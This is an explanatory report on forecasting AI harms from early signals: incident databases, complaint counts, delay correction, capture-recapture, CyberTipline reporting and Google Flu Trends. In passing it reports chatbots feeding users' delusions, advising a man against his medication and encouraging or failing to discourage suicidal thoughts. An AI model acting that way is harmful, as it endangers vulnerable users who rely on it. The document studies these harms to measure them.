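# Forecasting emerging AI harms from early adoption and incident signals

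## What does it take to forecast whether an AI harm will become widespread?

Forecasting an emerging AI harm means estimating how common a harm linked to AI systems will be later, using early and incomplete evidence. This evidence includes complaints, press stories, doctors' descriptions of single patients, search queries and user numbers. Most of the methods come from public health and drug safety, where officials often have to judge a danger before anyone has properly counted the cases. Researchers began adapting these methods to AI mainly in 2025 and 2026.

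In the summer of 2025, a US consumer-protection official might have asked whether complaints about chatbots feeding users' delusions pointed to a harm that would matter in two years. The Federal Trade Commission had received 93 complaints about ChatGPT over about a year, according to Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*. Some were about cancelling a subscription, but a handful alleged a newer problem, that long conversations had fed a user's delusions. A mother in Utah wrote that the chatbot was advising her son, who was in the middle of a breakdown, not to take his prescribed medication. Nobody had verified these accounts. Meanwhile, ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 300 million in January 2025 to about 850 million that December, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

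The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses consumer complaints about AI tools to decide where to investigate, a spokesperson told the news site FedScoop (*Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*). A handful of complaints can be enough for that purpose, but a two-year forecast requires much stronger evidence. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) says officials must choose between acting on limited information and waiting for data that may arrive too late. It recommends that governments rely less on predicted probabilities and more on general resilience. But officials still have to decide which harms to prepare for, and for that they need at least a rough idea of which ones are growing.

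### Incidents, exposure and time

An incident is one event in which an AI system contributed to harm. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses the word only for actual harm and calls a potential danger a hazard. But the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news stories, also includes near misses (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

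A dramatic AI incident may generate dozens of reports, while an ordinary one may generate none. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in the AI Incident Database in October 2025. Companies report few incidents themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them.

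Incidents are hard to count. Allmendinger and colleagues treat a continuing episode and the lawsuits that follow it as a single incident. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether one fault that hurts many people is one incident or many. A forecaster has to count such a fault as many incidents, because the aim is to predict how many people will be harmed.

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for a harm to occur, measured in units such as users, conversations or miles driven. The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure. It should include only harm beyond the background rate, which is how often the same outcome would occur without the AI system. Suppose one adult in 5,000 has a first psychotic episode each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Among ten million adult chatbot users, 2,000 would then have a first episode each year for those reasons. Some of them would be using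 the chatbot as they fell ill, and their families might well blame it.

Reporting delay is the gap between an event and its appearance in the data. It makes the latest month's count too low, and a nowcast corrects for this by estimating the present level from incomplete data. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) describes one form of nowcasting as estimating events that have occurred but that nobody has yet reported. If 40% of incidents usually reach a database within a month, and 12 have arrived for last month, the nowcast is 30. A forecast estimates a future level, with a probability or a range.

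Lead time is the time between a signal of a harm and the harm becoming widespread. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 incidents involving deepfakes, which are fabricated images, audio or video of real people. Raw counts surged in 2023. When the researchers adjusted for media attention and the availability of deepfake software, their algorithm placed the turning point in March 2022. This apparent year of lead time is visible only in hindsight, because the algorithm used data running to September 2025. An analyst in the spring of 2022 would not have had the later months of data that make the change stand out.

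### Why a rising count is ambiguous

Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues both warn that a raw count mixes the same three quantities. Written as an identity:

$$\text{expected reports} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm rate} \times \text{reporting probability}$$

Reporting probability is the chance that a harm that occurs is ever recorded in the source an analyst is using. The identity assumes one report per recorded incident, so the analyst has to merge duplicates first. In the hypothetical example below, reports quadruple from 10 to 40 a year for three unrelated reasons.

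| | Users | Harms per million users | Reporting probability | Actual harms | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 10 million | 20 | 5% | 200 | 10 |
| Use quadruples | 40 million | 20 | 5% | 800 | 40 |
| Product becomes more dangerous | 10 million | 80 | 5% | 800 | 40 |
| Newspapers take notice | 10 million | 20 | 20% | 200 | 40 |

An official who sees only the last column cannot distinguish these cases, and they call for different forecasts. Growth in use, which adoption models describe, continues until the product runs out of new users. A more dangerous product may become safer again with the next update. In the newspaper case, nothing has changed for the users. These changes can also combine. With 80 million users and half the original harm rate, the table would again show 40 reports, even though the product had become safer per user.

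When numbers are this small, the actual count can differ from the expected count by a large fraction. If incidents occur independently, a year with 10 expected reports will ordinarily produce anywhere from about 4 to 17.

Something close to the newspaper row happened in New Zealand, where the government moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine in 2017. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020) found in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* that reports of adverse reactions averaged 6 a month before any press coverage, 25.5 a month during a run of newspaper articles and 79 a month while television news covered the story. The switch had already taken place, so a surge in exposure probably doesn't explain the rise. MacKrill and colleagues attribute it to the nocebo effect, in which expecting side effects leads people to experience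 them or to blame the drug for common symptoms. But counts of reports can't show whether symptoms were new or whether patients had already had them and not reported them. Many earlier symptoms would have gone unreported, since previous estimates put reporting to national databases below 10% of reactions. Publicity can therefore change two factors in the identity at once, because it raises the reporting probability and sometimes the harm rate.

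Mengesha and colleagues separated the harm rate from the amount of use for a real AI harm. They looked at US conversations in which people sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and estimated how often the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. Such conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The harmful ones rose more slowly, from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the harm rate fell from 60% to a third. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories from an OECD collection of news reports, it contained one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025. On its own, that increase would suggest chatbots were getting more dangerous.

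The comparison is imperfect because the news cases involved physical harm, while the estimate covers bad replies. The estimate is also uncertain because it assumes that figures OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published about its own users apply to every other chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues also give only a 59% probability to their reading that use was rising while the harm rate fell.

### What "widespread" could mean

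Population scale is the point at which a harm counts as widespread, and people use at least three different tests for it.

One threshold for "widespread" is an absolute number. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of New York's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, set its threshold at death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or a billion dollars in damage; the final version dropped that threshold. Another is a share of people, such as one adult in a hundred. The last is whether the harm shows up in routine statistics such as hospital admissions, deaths or recorded crime.

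The invented product with 40 million users causes 800 harms a year, which is eight times the New York threshold if the harms are serious injuries. They affect only 0.002% of users, so a survey of 2,000 people would almost certainly miss them. Whether they show up in routine statistics depends on how common the harm already is. If the harm is an emergency visit for anxiety, and the country already records 300,000 of those a year, 800 more can't be distinguished from ordinary variation. If it is an injury that doctors used to see 50 times a year, hospitals will notice the increase within months.

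A harm can also affect many people without appearing in official records. If late-night chatbot use made 5% of adults lose an hour's sleep, a survey could easily find it, but no hospital or police record would contain it.

So the question should state the threshold before anyone looks at the trend. Mengesha and colleagues offer a template, which is to count the harms per period among a stated group with a stated opportunity for harm. The official of 2025 might ask whether more than one in 1,000 US adults who use a chatbot weekly will receive treatment in 2027 for delusions that a clinician links to that use. People will argue about the clinician's judgement, but they will be discussing the same number.

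### The order in which signals appear

Epidemiologists usually see an outbreak late and in stages. An infected person falls ill, seeks care, takes a test and perhaps enters hospital. Each step adds delay, so cases, admissions and deaths trail infections by days to weeks (*Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, 2026). AI harms pass through a similar chain, though nobody has measured its steps as carefully. The order below is typical but has many exceptions.

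| Signal | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| User numbers | Exposure | Whether anyone comes to harm, and how vulnerable the users are |
| Searches and online posts | Curiosity and worry | Whether the person searching has suffered anything; news moves it easily |
| Complaints and requests for help | People who recognise a problem and act on it | Those who feel ashamed, or do not connect the harm with AI |
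| Clinical case reports | How the harm unfolded in one patient | Frequency, and often cause |
| News stories and incident databases | Acute, dramatic events, mostly in English | Slow, private or diffuse harm |
| Company disclosures | Rates across a very large user base | Anything outside the company's own definitions |
| Representative surveys | The share of people affected | Rare harms, and harms that nobody thought to ask about |
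| Routine national statistics | Total outcomes in a country | AI's part in them, and small rises over the background rate |

Early signals arrive while there is still time to act, but they are a poorer guide than later ones to how many people a harm affects. The gap between early and later signals varies widely by type of harm. In the data of Abraham and colleagues, incidents with driverless cars took 170 days on average to enter the record, whereas the median delay for deepfakes after 2021 was one day. Once a harm is common enough, the early sources stop being useful. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this is true of sexual deepfakes made without consent, and that surveys and platform data must replace individual reports.

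### How to score a forecast

One outcome can't show that a forecast of "20% likely" was wrong, so scoring uses many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

Forecasts of a quantity are usually given as a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of intervals that did contain the value. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls a forecaster overconfident when their 80% intervals contain the outcome less than 80% of the time, and underconfident when they contain it more often than that.

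Very wide intervals make high coverage easy, so disease forecasters also charge for width. The interval score, on which lower is better, adds a penalty for misses:

$$\text{score} = \text{width} + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times \text{distance by which the outcome falls outside}$$

Here α is the probability left outside the interval, 0.2 for an 80% interval, so each report by which the outcome misses the interval adds 10 to the score. Lower scores are better. Suppose one analyst forecasts 20 to 60 reports and another forecasts 20 to 120. If 50 arrive, they score 40 and 100, so the narrow forecast does better. If 70 arrive, the narrow forecast scores 40 + 10 × 10 = 140, which is worse than the wide forecast's 100. The weighted interval score, standard in epidemic forecasting, averages the scores of several intervals with the error of the central estimate.

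A forecast's score means little without a baseline to compare it with. The usual one is a naive forecast that carries the last known value forward, as in *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026). In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) build their baseline from the previous week's hospital admissions plus random noise.

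Beating a baseline forecast is harder than it sounds. In the US government's influenza forecasting programme, only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in the 2021–22 season, and 12 of 18 did the following season (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*). For coronavirus variants, a simple baseline that pooled national data did about as well as, or slightly better than, most of the five models compared with it (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026, *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States*).

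The influenza programme's combined forecast was least reliable during the steep autumn rise, when accuracy mattered most. Its 95% intervals contained 81% of outcomes over the 2022–23 season, but in the worst week of that rise they contained only 29% for forecasts one week ahead. For forecasts four weeks ahead, the lowest figure was 15%. A new AI harm that becomes widespread will go through a similar period of rapid change early on. The influenza teams could also learn from new outcomes in all fifty states every week, whereas a two-year forecast about one AI harm produces a single outcome, two years later.

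## What do counts of incident reports show, and how can they be corrected?

Forecasts of AI harms often start from counts of incident reports, because these counts are public and go back years. The two best-known collections are the AI Incident Database, which belongs to the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover.

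### How the two databases collect incidents

Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether each one describes a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues found that by spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors passed on articles they came across rather than searching systematically. The database held 1,460 incidents that spring. By mid-November the site's numbering had reached 1828, though the highest number need not equal the total.

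How quickly entries are added depends partly on what the editors decide to look into. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026), one of the editors, counted 148 new entries for May to July 2026, 37% more than the 108 in Atherton's roundup for the three months to January. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of fake videos around its election and then searched older local coverage. Without those 15 entries, the rise would be 23%. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

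The OECD monitor relies on software instead of volunteers. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD introduced this procedure in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older entries to match. Until it finishes, a jump in the counts around that date may come from the change in method.

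In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 entries, roughly 5,000 more than in the spring. The total includes hazards, which an analyst counting harms has to remove first. Hazards made up more than a third of the entries in spring and six of the nine entries dated 2 December. One of those six was a warning by Elon Musk that AI could end humanity, and another was a talk the Greek prime minister gave to students about deepfakes.

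Mengesha and colleagues describe six hurdles between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to notice the harm and recognise AI's part in it. A record has to exist, and it has to reach a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. The pass rates at these hurdles multiply. If half of the incidents that reach each hurdle clear it, 1.6% of all incidents enter the database. If 60% clear each hurdle, 4.7% enter it, so the count triples even if the number of incidents hasn't changed.

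Some harms are far more likely to be recorded than others. A shocking reply from an American chatbot that goes viral will probably enter an incident database. Mengesha and colleagues contrast it with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the system disappears before anyone identifies the pattern. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes a similar gap for emotional dependence, which builds up slowly and rarely produces a single event to report. The study's records also contain no accounts from children themselves.

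Changes in press attention can raise or lower incident counts. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and Atherton told Booth that closer media scrutiny explained part of the rise. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes an opposite effect, in which each incident gets less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper offers only a suspicion, without measurements, that this loss of interest far outweighs the extra scrutiny.

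One way to correct counts of incident reports is to divide them by the total amount of AI news. According to OECD figures, coverage of incidents has grown but has fallen as a share of all AI stories. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, uses shares of coverage to compare 14 themes, including deepfakes, cyberattacks and child safety. These shares show which subjects are gaining attention relative to others, but not whether more people are being hurt, since a share also falls when coverage of product launches grows faster than coverage of harms.

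### Duplicates and bundles

The OECD monitor tends to count one incident as several. It adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. Lawsuits, inquests and long features usually come out months after a death. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for chatbots and self-harm, as described earlier, they first found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, only a handful of cases remained, too few to estimate a growth rate.

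The AI Incident Database sometimes has the reverse problem, in that a single entry can cover thousands of harms. Incident 1824, for example, is a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. The same self-harm search found only 12 matching entries in the database for 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues' software estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of these came from two entries, one of them about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Counting entries gives that statement the same weight as a single death, while adding up the estimated harms lets one company announcement dominate the total.

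Combining databases creates more duplicates. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) pooled 9,705 entries from these two databases and a third, the AIAAIC Repository, without removing incidents that appeared in more than one. Allmendinger and colleagues tried to merge duplicates. They grouped similarly worded records dated within 45 days of each other, then asked a language model which ones described the same incident. They instructed it to keep records separate when in doubt, because a missed merge leaves a duplicate while a wrong merge erases an incident. This produced 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026, of which 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor. The rule is sensible for an archive, but it means the remaining errors mostly inflate the count.

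### The CyberTipline and its "Generative AI" box

Even a count without duplicates can mislead if people interpret the reporting form differently. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the US system for reporting the sexual exploitation of children online. US companies must report child sexual abuse material there when they become aware of it on their platforms, and the form has a box labelled "Generative AI". NCMEC received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to its *Generative AI (GAI)*.

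In July 2025 the New York Times reported that there had been 485,000 such reports in the first half of the year, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. A press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating. But 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon, and for six months nobody outside the company seems to have explained publicly what they were.

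Amazon had sent 1.1 million reports of suspected child sexual abuse material by the end of 2025. Bloomberg found out in January 2026 that these reports came from scanning AI training data for matches with known abuse images of real children. Amazon told Bloomberg that none of them concerned AI-generated material. It had also deliberately set a loose threshold for a match, which produced many false positives. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that the reporting form gave no way to distinguish these reports from reports of new AI-made images.

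Projecting one more year of the same growth from the raw counts would have given a forecast of about 34 million AI-related reports for 2026. That is more than the 21.3 million reports of every kind that the CyberTipline received in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

| Reports included | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Forecast for 2026 if growth repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI-related reports | 67,000 | 1.5 million | 22-fold | 34 million |
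| Amazon's removed from 2025 only | 67,000 | 400,000 | 6-fold | 2.4 million |
| Amazon's removed from both years | 36,000 | 400,000 | 11-fold | 4.4 million |

The last row is a guess. It assumes that all 30,759 reports Amazon's AI division filed in 2024, by Pfefferkorn's figures, were AI-related. So even after the correction, the forecast changes by almost a factor of two depending on how many of those reports were AI-related. None of the three forecasts is good, since nothing suggests that a single year's growth will repeat, but the first would be wrong even if it did.

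Of the remaining 400,000 reports, about 182,000 involved people possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse images. Only about 7,000 of these concerned images that someone had made or possessed. In most of the others, a user had put an existing abuse file into an AI tool. Another 133,000 mentioned AI without enough detail to show its role. Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that reports of AI-generated abuse material were very low in volume, which fits the 7,000 much better than the 182,000. A forecaster has to decide whether the harm being forecast includes attempts. NCMEC's report gives no matching figures for 2024, so neither number yields a growth rate.

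The same system also undercounts. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated. Companies had flagged just over 11,000, although NCMEC added an option in October 2023 to flag individual files. The companies' flags missed most of the AI-made material, while another series from the same system greatly exaggerated the amount. Collecting more reports would not have fixed either error.

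A few companies dominate series like this, so a new procedure at one of them can change the national total. Five companies sent more than three-quarters of all CyberTipline reports in 2025. New laws can also change the total, as when reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% that year after reporting became compulsory.

Counts of images that trained reviewers have examined show slower growth. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be nearly three times the 2025 total, which is still a fast increase. These counts also depend on how much time reviewers spend searching, since more searching will probably find more images.

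### Correcting for reporting delay

After removing duplicates and interpreting the reports, an analyst still needs to nowcast the counts for the most recent months, based on how long past incidents took to enter the data.

The analyst first measures the time between event and report for past incidents where both dates are known. Abraham and colleagues did this for self-driving vehicles. They discarded records in which the report came before the event or more than five years after it, which usually made up 8–13% of their data.

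The next step is to find F(d), the share of reports that arrive within d days of the event. Abraham and colleagues fitted a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. For self-driving incidents the centre of that curve, μ, was 2.84 and its spread, σ, was 2.59, with delays measured in days. The share is then

$$F(d) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln d - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

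where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For 30 days, ln 30 is 3.40, and (3.40 − 2.84) / 2.59 is 0.22. About 59% of a bell curve lies below 0.22, so 59% of incidents appear within 30 days. The same calculation gives 74% within 90 days and 88% within a year.

As in the earlier nowcast example, the estimate is the number known so far divided by that share:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n}{F(d)}$$

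If 10 incidents from a particular day or week are known 30 days later, the estimated total is 10 / 0.59, or about 17. Even if the delay curve is exactly right, chance alone gives a 90% range of about 12 to 23.

The formula is easy to apply to the wrong age. On the last day of a month, that month's incidents are between 0 and 30 days old, so most have had less than 30 days to reach the database. Averaged over the month, the fitted curve implies that only 44% have appeared. Ten known incidents would then imply a total of about 23, not the 17 obtained by treating them all as 30 days old. For incidents only a day old, the share is 14%, so each report counts as about seven incidents and the estimate is close to worthless.

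Instead of a curve, analysts can also use a table that sorts incidents by when they happened and how long they took to be reported. The numbers below are invented and represent the reports available at the end of April.

| Month of event | Reported same month | 1 month later | 2 months later | 3 months later | Known so far | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
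| February | 15 | 5 | 3 | – | 23 | 26 |
| March | 18 | 5 | – | – | 23 | 29 |
| April | 21 | – | – | – | 21 | 35 |

The dashes are reports that have not had time to arrive. The analyst estimates them from how the counts for earlier months grew. Incidents from January, February and March had 45 reports in the month they happened and 59 a month later, a factor of 1.31. In the second month after the incidents, the count for January and February grew from 36 to 41, a factor of 1.14. In the third, January's count grew from 18 to 20, a factor of 1.11. Multiplying April's 21 reports by all three factors gives 35. The harm appears to level off in February in the known totals, but it rises every month in the corrected ones. The correction assumes that January's count is complete after three months, which would be optimistic for self-driving incidents.

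The long tail of delays makes the correction less reliable than the formula suggests. The lognormal curve fitted to self-driving incidents implies an average delay of about 490 days, whereas Abraham and colleagues observed an average of 170. Most of the implied average comes from delays of more than five years, which they had excluded. They corrected only the latest six months because 95% of the observed delays were shorter than that, but the fitted curve puts only 82% of delays within six months. For a six-month-old incident count, the observed delays imply adding about 5%, and the fitted curve implies adding about 22%.

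Delay correction gives badly wrong estimates when delays change. Suppose growing attention has raised the share of incidents reported within 30 days from 59% to 90%, but an analyst still uses the old figure. From ten known incidents, the analyst would estimate 17 when the true number is about 11, and would mistake faster reporting for a surge in incidents. If editors fall behind, the estimate will be too low.

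Such a change is hard to detect because last month's incidents always appear to have short delays. Those with long delays aren't in the data yet. Incidents can also be added years later. Between May and July 2026, the AI Incident Database added a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021. Abraham and colleagues leave models in which delays can vary over time to future research.

The correction also covers only incidents that someone will eventually report. As time passes, F(d) approaches 100% of those reports, not 100% of harms. For instance, official crash records for self-driving cars in California contain up to 22 collisions a month, while the AI Incident Database never recorded more than four incidents a month, a gap that adjusting for delay would not close.

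### Estimating what nobody reported

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two lists of incidents to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then check how many fish in the next catch are marked. With incidents, appearing on the first list takes the place of the mark.

Suppose one list contains 60 incidents, another contains 40, and 20 appear on both. The second list has caught 20 of the first list's 60, or a third. If it catches a third of all incidents, its 40 entries imply a total of 120. The general formula is

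$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of incidents on both. The two lists together contain 80 different incidents, so an estimated 40 are on neither.

Estimating the total number of incidents from the overlap between two lists works only if both lists cover the same kind of incident over the same period, the analyst can tell when two entries match, and appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. News-based lists don't meet the last condition. Suppose there are 120 incidents, and lists of 60 and 40 would share 20 if they were independent. If both follow the same newspapers, they might share 32 instead. The estimate then falls to 75, and because the lists contain 68 different incidents, only 7 appear to be missing when the real number is 52. Differences between incidents cause the same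 error. A fatal crash will probably be on both lists and a little-noticed case of discrimination on neither, so the lists look more complete than they are.

Poor matching, by contrast, raises the estimate. If an analyst recognises only 10 of the 20 shared incidents, the estimate doubles to 240. Allmendinger and colleagues' rule of keeping records separate when a match is doubtful would therefore raise a capture-recapture estimate.

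*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies a more elaborate version to deaths at sea, which are also recorded partly through the press. It sorts incidents into hidden groups with different chances of being recorded. The model estimates that existing records include 53–72% of fatal incidents and 62–81% of deaths, which suggests that larger disasters are more likely to be recorded. The paper notes that its estimate of missing deaths is too low if the media repeat other sources. It also finds that the overall share of unrecorded deaths stayed fairly stable, perhaps because large incidents became more likely to be recorded while the average incident became smaller, and these changes offset each other.

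Correcting for missing cases can change a comparison as well as a total. Researchers found that the annual rate of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, was 0.57 per 100,000 among military personnel who deployed to the 1991 Gulf War and 0.38 among those who did not. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) corrects for patients missing from the lists and raises these rates to 0.76 and 0.44. The ratio between the groups rises from 1.5 to 1.7 because the lists had missed a larger share of the deployed patients. A comparison of complaints about two chatbots could be misleading in the same way if the users of one were more likely to complain.

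Mengesha and colleagues think the two AI incident databases probably draw on largely the same sources, so they are a poor pair for capture-recapture. Pairing one of them with a list that doesn't depend on journalists, such as insurance claims or hospital records, would work better.

Another approach is to survey people who have suffered the harm, ask whether they reported it, and multiply the official count to account for those who didn't. If a survey finds 80 people who lost money to a cloned voice, and 4 of them told the authorities, the reporting probability is 5%. The multiplier is then 20, so 1,500 official reports imply 30,000 victims.

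The weak part of this calculation is the number 4. With so few people, the true reporting probability could plausibly be from about 1.4% to 12%, which puts the number of victims between roughly 12,000 and 109,000. The method also assumes that the survey and the authorities define the harm the same way, and that victims remember it and are willing to talk about it. For AI harms, victims must also know that AI was involved, and many can't. Booth reports that more than a third of the incidents recorded since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer, often because nobody can tell which tool a scammer used.

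A multiplier from a single survey corrects the level of a harm but not its trend. If the official count rises from 1,500 to 3,000 and the analyst multiplies both by 20, the estimate still doubles, even if the harm didn't increase and people just became twice as likely to report it. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2015) notes that the under-reporting models it reviewed all assume a constant reporting probability. Under that assumption, an analyst interested only in growth doesn't need the multiplier, because the same bias affects both periods and cancels out. But the reporting probability can easily change for a harm that has just become famous, and the analyst then needs a new survey for each period.

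### Harms that take years to appear

The methods so far assume that a harm happens on a particular date and that somebody could report it soon afterwards. But some harms develop so slowly that even the victim doesn't notice for years. Back-calculation infers past exposures from the cases that have appeared since. Epidemiologists developed it in the 1980s to estimate past HIV infections from new AIDS diagnoses.

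The method needs the distribution of the time from exposure to diagnosis. The expected number of diagnoses in year t is a sum over earlier years:

$$D_t = \sum_{s \le t} H_s \, f(t-s)$$

H is the number of people whose exposure in year s will eventually make them ill, and f is the share of them diagnosed a given number of years later. The analyst knows D, assumes f, and solves for H.

Suppose chatbot use causes a condition, and 10% of the people who develop it are diagnosed in the year of exposure, 20% one year later, 30% two years later and 40% three years later. Clinics diagnose 10 patients in 2023, 40 in 2024 and 110 in 2025. The 10 patients in 2023 are a tenth of the people harmed that year, so 100 people were harmed. Of the 40 patients in 2024, 20 were harmed in 2023. The other 20 are a tenth of the people harmed in 2024, so 200 people were harmed that year. The same calculation gives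 400 for 2025.

Clinics have therefore seen 160 patients out of an eventual 700. If every chatbot closed at the end of 2025, clinics would still see 180 patients from the existing group in 2026, 200 in 2027 and 160 in 2028. Someone watching only the clinics would see patient numbers rise for two years after the chatbots had closed.

These estimates depend heavily on the assumed delays. If the share diagnosed in the first year is 5% instead of 10%, and the share in the last year is 45% instead of 40%, the same clinic figures imply that 200 people were harmed in 2023, none in 2024 and 1,000 in 2025. Analysts usually rule out such jumps by requiring the number harmed to follow a smooth curve, but the estimates then depend partly on the curve they choose. The estimate for the latest year is always the weakest because it is based on the few patients who fell ill quickly. In the original example,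 each extra patient in 2025 adds ten people to that year's estimate.

Back-calculation also assumes that doctors diagnose every case, or a constant share of them, and that the delay is the same for everyone. Forecasters of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, did not know the delay. For a slow AI harm such as emotional dependence, an analyst would need to know how long after their first conversation with a chatbot users usually reach a clinic. Companies may also replace the chatbot several times during that period, so delays measured on the first patients might not apply to people who start using one now.

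## Do search trends and requests for help give earlier warning?

People often search the web or ask for help before they see a doctor, and usually long before a journalist hears about their problem. Records of searches and requests for help might therefore show a harm growing before clinics or incident databases do. Google Flu Trends, the best-known attempt to use searches this way, estimated US influenza activity from 2008 to 2015. Its estimates were good at first but later had two large errors that would be easy to repeat with AI harms.

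### How Google Flu Trends worked

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the percentage of doctor's visits that involve influenza-like illness, but the figure comes out one to two weeks late. Google's engineers wanted to estimate it within a day. They took the 50 million most common searches from 2003 to 2008, counted how often each was made per week in each state, and divided by all searches from that state. Without this division, general growth in internet use would look like an outbreak.

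The engineers' software chose the searches without using medical knowledge. It tested each of the 50 million separately in nine regions and ranked them by how closely they followed the CDC's percentage. A search that matched in all nine regions was less likely to be a coincidence. The engineers then tried combining different numbers of searches from the top of the list, and the top 45 gave the best fit to data they had held back. Some coincidental matches still ranked in the top 100, including "high school basketball", because the basketball season overlaps with the flu season.

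The final model had a single input:

$$\text{logit}(I_t) = \alpha \, \text{logit}(Q_t) + \varepsilon$$

Here I is the share of doctor's visits in week t that involve flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that match one of the 45 chosen queries, and ε is the error. The logit of a share p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of its odds. If α were 1, doubling the odds of a flu search would double the estimated odds of a flu visit, whether the people searching were ill or had just watched the news.

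The estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's figures in the weeks used for fitting, and 0.97 in 42 later weeks. The engineers warned that panic among healthy people could inflate the estimates.

This speed came from faster counting, and there is little evidence that people searched before they saw a doctor. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the weeks when Google's and the CDC's series first rose above their epidemic thresholds. In four of the six flu seasons from 2003 to 2009, Google's national series crossed its threshold one to three weeks after the CDC's. A three-week lag, as in 2003–04, would cancel out the advantage of publishing sooner.

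### The missed wave and the overestimate

Flu Trends almost entirely missed the first wave of the H1N1 influenza pandemic in spring 2009. Olson and colleagues added up how far each week's percentage of flu-like illness rose above its baseline. The total was 10.3 points in the CDC's data and 0.3 in Google's, about 3% as much. In New York City, flu-like illness peaked at 14.3% of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate peaked at 1.4%.

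*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, found that people's searches changed in 2009. Searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia made up 48% of the original model's volume, and people made fewer of them that year than expected from earlier seasons. The outbreak also began in spring, when sick people may use different search terms than in winter. Searches for "swine flu" were popular, but the model did not include them because they had not risen and fallen with influenza in previous years.

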